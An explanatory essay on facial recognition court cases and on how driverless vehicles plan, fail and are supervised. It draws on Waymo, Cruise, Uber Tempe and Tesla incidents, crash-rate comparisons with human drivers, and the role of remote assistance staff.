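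Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and on whom to use the cameras. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. It held that the policy's rules on watchlists, locations and senior approval were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the judgment an important victory for public safety. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown* that an appeal would follow.

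Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks should* that the judgment is narrower than the headlines suggested. The court considered only the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. It did not decide whether the technology is a good policing tool, and nobody had asked it to rule on whether the policy was proportionate. A policy can control where cameras go without ensuring that the officers beside them properly consider whether an alert is false.

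### Detroit's rules and the Kentucky ruling

Jacksonville Beach already had a written rule that face search results were "strictly investigative leads" and that officers had to make their own identification before acting, but it included no instructions for doing so. The ACLU of Florida complains that the rule set no standard for the still image, didn't list the evidence an officer needed before arranging a line-up or applying for a warrant, and didn't require a supervisor to review the case. An investigator could read the rule, arrange a line-up and honestly believe that he had complied.

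Detroit adopted more specific rules in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may not arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a face search followed directly by a line-up. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

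These rules are useful because of the order they set. If a detective has to find other evidence before she shows anyone a line-up, she can't use the witness's choice as that evidence. In Dillon's case, police would have needed something to connect him with Jacksonville Beach, and they had nothing. However, rules about evidence don't require an officer to report what counts against a match, and O'Connell's worst alleged failure was leaving such evidence out of the warrant application. The complaint lists no wrongful arrest in Detroit after the settlement, but this is weak evidence that the rules work, because cases take a long time to become public.

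In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky dealt with a case about the concealed use of face recognition. A man had tried to cash a forged cheque at a bank in Florence, and a detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still of the man's face through face recognition software. Kilmer settled on Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found Osorio's police photograph using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail, and a grand jury indicted him before prosecutors dropped the case because he had been at work in Nebraska at the time.

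The judge, S. Chad Meredith, held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared Kilmer to a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then tells a court he used investigative tools. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but saw little difference in principle between trusting either without question. Florence's own policy had also warned Kilmer that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

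Meredith refused Kilmer qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He did so at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's account is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win immunity if the evidence does not support that account.

The ruling gives detectives a personal reason to investigate beyond a face search and to tell the judge that they ran one. Its effect for someone in Dillon's position is less clear, because Kilmer allegedly had no corroboration, whereas O'Connell had a witness who said she was certain. Before the ruling could help such a person, a court would have to accept that a line-up built around a face match adds little to the match, which is already a premise of Detroit's rules.

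## How a driverless vehicle decides what to do

An automated driving system works in three stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction estimates what everyone nearby will do next, and planning sets the car's path and speed. The system repeats this cycle several times a second, nearly always without requesting human input.

### From sensors to steering

Cameras record colour and shape, radar measures how fast objects are moving, and lidar times laser pulses to measure distance. Neural networks turn these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. These are estimates, and anything the networks fail to detect is missing from the list.

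For each road user on the list, the software then predicts several possible movements and gives each a probability. It might give a cyclist approaching a parked van a 90 per cent chance of moving out around it and a 10 per cent chance of stopping.

A sensible rule can become dangerous when a vehicle's predictions are wrong. Waymo's rule against blocking buses existed before the August 2025 software release. According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the rule made cars drive past stopped school buses only after that release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions.

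The planner generates many possible trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every point over the next few seconds. It calculates a cost for each one and follows the cheapest until the next cycle. A simple cost function has four parts:

J = w₁R + w₂V + w₃D + w₄U

R is the collision risk, meaning the chance of hitting someone multiplied by how badly it would hurt them. V measures violations of traffic rules, D is delay, and U is discomfort from hard braking or swerving. Each w is a weight, a number that determines how much its term counts.

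Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic. The planner compares three trajectories, scored on an arbitrary scale. The weights on rules, delay and comfort are all 1, and the last two columns show each trajectory's total penalty under two weights on collision risk.

| Trajectory | Risk | Rules | Delay | Discomfort | Cost, risk weight 2 | Cost, risk weight 4 |
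|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1 metre, inside the lane | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **6** | 12 |
| Pass at 1.5 metres, over the line | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | **10** |
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

In each of these cases the road, the cyclist and the predictions are the same, and only the risk weight changes. With a weight of 2, the car passes one metre from the cyclist. With a weight of 4, it crosses the line and leaves a metre and a half. Above 6, it stays behind the cyclist.

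Whoever sets the weight a planner gives to collision risk decides how much delay passengers should accept to spare a cyclist a small risk, and how readily the car should break a rule to do so. These are moral choices, and engineers make them months before the car meets the cyclist. No weight is neutral, and a planner that minimised only collision risk would never move the car. Human drivers make the same trade-off, usually without noticing, but an engineer's choice affects every cyclist the fleet passes, not just those one driver passes.

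Real planners are more complicated than this. They may treat some rules as absolute limits. Many also now learn part of their behaviour from recorded driving, so the trade-off depends partly on which drivers the engineers chose to copy. Companies rarely publish the details.

Recalls sometimes reveal a little about how the software ranks dangers. In May 2026 seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, says that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo changed the priority and had updated every affected car by the end of June. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three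 Waymo cars drove into another construction zone on 5 November. The recall report doesn't say whether the priority was a numerical weight like those in the table, but somebody had wrongly ranked one danger above another.

### Whom to spare, and who bears the risk

Most public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has concerned a much rarer choice. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, describes an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car will kill when it can't stop in time, for example an elderly passenger or a child on the crossing. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. They varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

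The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over the other factors.

Countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern consisted largely of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for people over pets was weaker in the Southern. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion might therefore need different software for Tokyo and Bogotá. However, the players were volunteers, many of them young men, so the results don't represent any country's population. Even a representative survey couldn't establish whether people's preferences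 are right.

In Germany, an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister had already rejected one of those preferences. Its 20 rules, published in 2017, require cars to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people, which most players would approve of. But when an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting one victim against another. They do allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission thought that nobody could fully standardise decisions in genuine dilemmas in advance, because the right decision depends on the situation.

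Many philosophers and engineers reply that such dilemmas rarely occur. The software would have to predict correctly that every option would kill someone, while the car still had enough time and grip to take any of them. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that ordinary situations raise more important questions, such as how to approach a crossing when something blocks the view.

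In Santa Monica, for example, a Waymo car collided with a girl who ran out from a queue of cars. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school. It was travelling at 17 miles per hour, well below the limit of 25, although a zone with a limit of 15 had ended about 40 feet earlier.

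Once the girl was in the road, there was little left to decide. The debatable choice was how fast to drive past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car needs about half as much road to stop from 12 miles per hour as from 17. Driving at 12 past every such line would delay many people to protect the few children who run out, and whether the car drives that slowly depends on the weights in its planner.

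Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, made a related point in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019). A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist can move slightly towards either. Moving towards the lorry protects the cyclist but puts the passenger at more risk. Over millions of trips, the chosen position affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die, even though no single trip involves a decision to kill anyone.

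*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that estimates the risk each trajectory poses to each person. It applies five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and impose no risk above a maximum.

These principles can conflict. Suppose that staying in the middle of the lane gives the cyclist a 3-in-a-million chance of serious injury and the passenger a 1-in-a-million chance. Moving towards the lorry lowers the cyclist's chance to 2 in a million and raises the passenger's to 2.5. The total rises from 4 to 4.5, so minimising total risk favours staying in the middle. But the risk to the worst-off person falls from 3 to 2.5, and the gap between the two people shrinks from 2 to 0.5, so priority for the worst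 off and equal treatment both favour moving over.

The researchers compared the effects of the principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Their planner still needs weights to combine the principles, and choosing those weights is a moral decision. But a regulator could read the weights and ask for different ones. That seems better than a planner whose treatment of cyclists emerges from a hundred technical settings. Simulation can't show, however, how well a car would estimate these tiny risks in traffic.

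### Hand signals, floodwater and a person under the car

Even well-chosen weights don't help if the software misinterprets the scene. A crossing guard who raises a palm towards a car is telling the driver to stop, but one who raises it towards a child may be about to wave the car through. The software has to recognise the gesture and work out whom it is for. A local driver may tell from the guard's gaze, or from knowing that the guard always lets a few cars go first.

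Waymo had trouble with a similar signal on 6 November 2026. The California Highway Patrol was conducting a traffic break in San Francisco, in which officers use their cars to slow or hold the traffic behind them. Kelety reports that a video shows a Waymo car trying to get past. Most drivers would understand that they shouldn't overtake a police car just because the road ahead of it is empty, even if they had never seen a traffic break.

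On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but continued driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, but didn't make the software better at deciding whether to cross a flooded road. This was a sensible human judgement about the limits of the machine, but it wasn't enough. In May the company suspended service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

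The worst known failure of this kind involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then drove about 20 feet towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

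Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some types of collision, which is usually the right thing to do. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the system failed to identify her correctly. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

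Someone who has just seen a pedestrian fly towards the bonnet and then disappear will wonder where she went, even without a rule about people trapped under cars. The software had a procedure to follow after a crash but no reliable way to detect that this crash was an exception. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. The change covers people trapped under a car but not other exceptions that nobody has thought of.

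California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because the company hadn't been open about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### The school bus violations

The school bus rule requires much less interpretation than a hand signal. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that all 50 states require drivers to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. But Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the rule in two cities.

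Atlanta's school district counted six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses from May to November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The one on 22 September led federal regulators to open an inquiry in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm.

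The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district's lawyer, in one of them the car drove on "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the child was still in the road. Nobody was hurt in either city.

Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By then Austin had reported a twentieth citation, issued after the fix.

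The August software release probably does not explain every case. At least one of the Atlanta cases seems to have happened in May, before that release existed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, while Austin alone had issued 20. Other faults probably contributed, and fixing one fault would have left the others in place.

NHTSA opened its November 2026 inquiry to find out whether the fix had worked and what had caused the later violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. At least one of those violations, on 12 January, followed a wrong answer from a remote worker. Waymo said it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because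 schools close for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it.

These cases are poor evidence that driving needs moral judgement, because the judgement was already written into the law and the cars failed to follow it. They do show a danger that human drivers don't pose in the same way. One driver's misunderstanding of a rule doesn't spread to other drivers, but a faulty software release can put the same mistake into thousands of cars within weeks. The advantage is that a good fix also reaches all those cars.

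### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Judging whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers requires comparing their crashes per mile. Incidents like these aren't enough, because human drivers also hit children, enter floodwater and pass stopped school buses.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, than the human benchmarks. The researchers work for Waymo, but a peer-reviewed journal published the paper, and anyone can download the underlying crash data.

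Waymo's latest update covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. About 3 crashes seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The table compares the number of injury crashes of each type that Waymo's cars had with the number expected for human drivers.

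| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

The results depend heavily on the expected numbers, which Waymo bases on police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles and a fleet's record includes only its own. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by district.

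The allowance for unreported crashes rests on a national estimate that may not hold in these cities. Without it, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74 per cent lower.

A more serious complaint is that the benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Many people would like to know whether the car is safer than a sober driver who is watching the road, but Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Human drivers also tend to have older cars than Waymo's, but this seems to matter little. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

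Empty cars distort the comparison too. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from all operators and found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. A crash is less likely to injure anyone if one of the vehicles is empty, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injury. However, empty cars can't explain why so few pedestrians and cyclists are hurt. Waymo also points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were less frequent too, by 82 per cent.

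The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged which were serious enough that someone would normally call the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Austin figure comes from just 555,000 miles, so one crash more or less would change it a lot. The direction of the overall result is hard to doubt, although IIHS relied on mileage that Waymo published and crash reports that the operators wrote.

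Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for such a comparison. Jang avoided the problem by looking only at the kinds of crash that occurred. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into them. Leaving out Waymo hardly changed the ratio, but so few crashes remained that the true ratio could be much higher.

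### Too few miles to count deaths

None of these figures establishes that driverless cars kill fewer people. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every death on the road, so even a large fleet takes years to produce a useful number. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in N miles, the highest death rate that is still consistent with its record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, is about

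r = 3 / N

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this reasoning to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and further to show that it was better. Waymo has almost reached that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries.

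The fall in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, because speeding, alcohol and distraction cause many of both. But a system could prevent thousands of ordinary crashes and still cause a rare type of fatal crash that human drivers would avoid. The Cruise collision is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### What requiring a driver would cost

This record is the strongest argument against requiring a human driver. If average drivers had driven Waymo's 271 million miles, the benchmark implies about 1,020 injury crashes instead of about 180. Supporters of such a requirement would have to explain to the extra victims why having a human driver justified their injuries. The machine's lack of moral understanding would be a weak answer, since most of these people would be hurt by drivers who looked away, drove too fast or misjudged a turn. The German commission accepted the same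 comparison when it held that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving.

The argument applies only to Waymo's cars on the kinds of road they have already driven. A new company can't rely on Waymo's record, and one software release can change a fleet's behaviour. A lower total also doesn't resolve the Austin school district's objection, which was about who should bear the remaining risk.

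Waymo's benchmark doesn't include freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have appeared in a crash rate even if the benchmark had covered freeways. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its cities. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

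## How people supervise vehicles, on board and from a distance

Waymo's freeway specialists watch a car that nearly always drives correctly and take over when it doesn't. Its remote assistance staff answer questions from cars that may be thousands of miles away. Neither job is much like driving, and whether a person can do either one depends mostly on how much time they have and how many cars they look after.

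### Why attention falls as the system improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with having people monitor machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave a person to handle whatever the machine can't. That person has to take over only when the task is hard, without the regular practice that would help. Bainbridge also cited experiments which suggested that even a motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it.

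The more reliable the system, the harder it is for a monitor to stay attentive. Suppose a car averages 30 miles per hour and its monitor has to step in once every 100 miles, or about every three hours. If engineers improve the car so that she has to step in only once every 10,000 miles, she will wait about 330 hours, or more than eight working weeks. She could look away at any point during that wait without consequence, so she comes to believe that watching is unnecessary.

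Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the effect of constant reliability in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did much better, so the problem seems to come partly from how people divide their attention.

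After noticing a problem, a person still needs time to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), a car travels about 80 metres in that time. Some drivers take much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton gave 26 drivers in a simulator non-urgent requests to take control, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to respond.

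Most of these experiments measured how fast people respond to an alert. If a car fails to detect a hazard, its monitor may get no alert and have to notice the hazard herself.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, the only person monitoring it. The table is based on the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

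| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Hasn't yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
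| 1.2 | Changes back to "bicycle", predicts a collision and holds back braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber's monitors said they routinely saw people do this.

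Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the person monitoring the car time to take over. But the system didn't alert that person when the pause began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software wouldn't use it even to reduce the force of the impact.

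Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

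About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person used to record unusual events on a laptop. After the change, the driver also did this, on a tablet, which sometimes meant she looked away from the road.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone, but the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, without incident.

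On that same trip, Vasquez took control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, so she could take over when alerted. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to avoid the crash.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person who takes the blame protects the system. She opens with the Tempe crash but develops the idea from older accidents, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor and were misled by the level in another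 tank.

Criminal proceedings in Tempe followed the same pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face charges, for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

But Elish's term fits only if the person also had little control. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments. Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view of a lit road, and she was not allowed to use her phone. She meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility better than the operators do, because she could have watched the road and knew that she was supposed to.

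But she had no say in the other decisions that made her inattention so dangerous. Uber had good reason to expect some monitors to look away. Its managers seldom checked the cameras inside the cars, and usually only after someone had reported a problem, yet in less than a year they found 18 monitors breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Having found so many with so few checks, its managers should have assumed that they were missing others.

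Considering how that night might have gone differently helps to divide the responsibility for Herzberg's death. She would probably have lived if an attentive monitor had been in Vasquez's place, but she might still have died with another monitor chosen at random from Uber's staff. She would probably also have lived if the Volvo's own braking had been switched on, even if Vasquez had never looked up.

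When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited speeds to 25 miles per hour, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes suggest how much control the company had all along. Vasquez deserved some blame for not watching, but she became a moral crumple zone to the extent that her conviction took the place of a judgment on Uber.

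The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Tesla's drivers and Avride's monitors

Vasquez had three weeks of training and was paid to watch the road. People who buy a car with driver assistance also have to watch the road, but they aren't paid to do it and usually haven't been trained.

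NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Many of the drivers braked or steered too late, or not at all.

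NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use Autopilot. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings and controls. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough, partly because crashes continued in cars that had received the update.

In each of the 211 crashes, the driver was supposed to be the safeguard and had time to act. The crashes are therefore better evidence about supervision than about whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, which can't be judged without a crash rate.

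In one such case, a civil jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control.

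In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury put the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, making Tesla's share about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026.

The verdict shows that the nearest human does not always take all the blame. Jurors could find both that McGee had behaved badly and that Tesla had made his behaviour more likely or more dangerous. Criminal courts are less suited to dividing blame this way because they have to convict or acquit each defendant.

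Self-driving cars can crash even with a paid monitor present. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, which supplies self-driving taxis to Uber's ride service in Dallas. According to the Dallas Observer, Avride's cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the beginning of December, all with a monitor present. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down behind traffic and hit stationary objects. One crash caused a minor injury. NHTSA said the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

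Avride's monitors may have prevented other crashes, since the count includes only crashes that happened. Measuring how much monitors help requires knowing how often they stepped in and judging what would have happened otherwise. But the crashes do show that having someone in the seat isn't enough to make a weak system safe, so a company's use of monitors shouldn't count as proof of safety.

### What remote staff may do

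In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Remote staff can offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, but they can't steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody responds, the lorry is supposed to make itself safe, perhaps by leaving the freeway.

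Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement, in which agents answer requests from the cars instead of watching them. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the next available agent with the right training answers, usually within seconds. The agent may have to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty or, in harder cases, suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits and can reject the advice. Waymo says the software resolves most requests before an agent answers.

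Waymo has a separate team in the United States that deals with collisions, the police and towing. The team can also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla's staff can go further and drive a car directly, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour.

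### A wrong answer in Austin

The school bus incident of 12 January 2026 is a hard test of Waymo's claim that its cars can reject bad advice. It happened at about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The Waymo car was coming towards the stopped bus, and NTSB gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle had done so.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
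3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

The car was behaving correctly until it received the answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, and it isn't known what the agent saw on the screen or for how long. Waymo measures its agents partly by how quickly and accurately they handle requests. Measuring speed might encourage hasty answers, but nothing published so far shows that it did here.

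*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on the senator's inquiry, asks whether this agent had an American driving licence and whether the images arrived late. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation. A short delay probably doesn't explain it either. Waymo says the typical one-way delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the view of a bus picking up children hardly changes in that time.

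The report's stronger point is about why the car followed the advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much less able to reject an answer about what it is seeing, because it sends such questions when its own perception is uncertain. The "No" removed the car's reason for waiting, and the road ahead was presumably clear enough to drive on. The ability to reject unsafe paths is therefore only a weak safeguard against factual mistakes, though it is useful against bad suggestions about where to drive.

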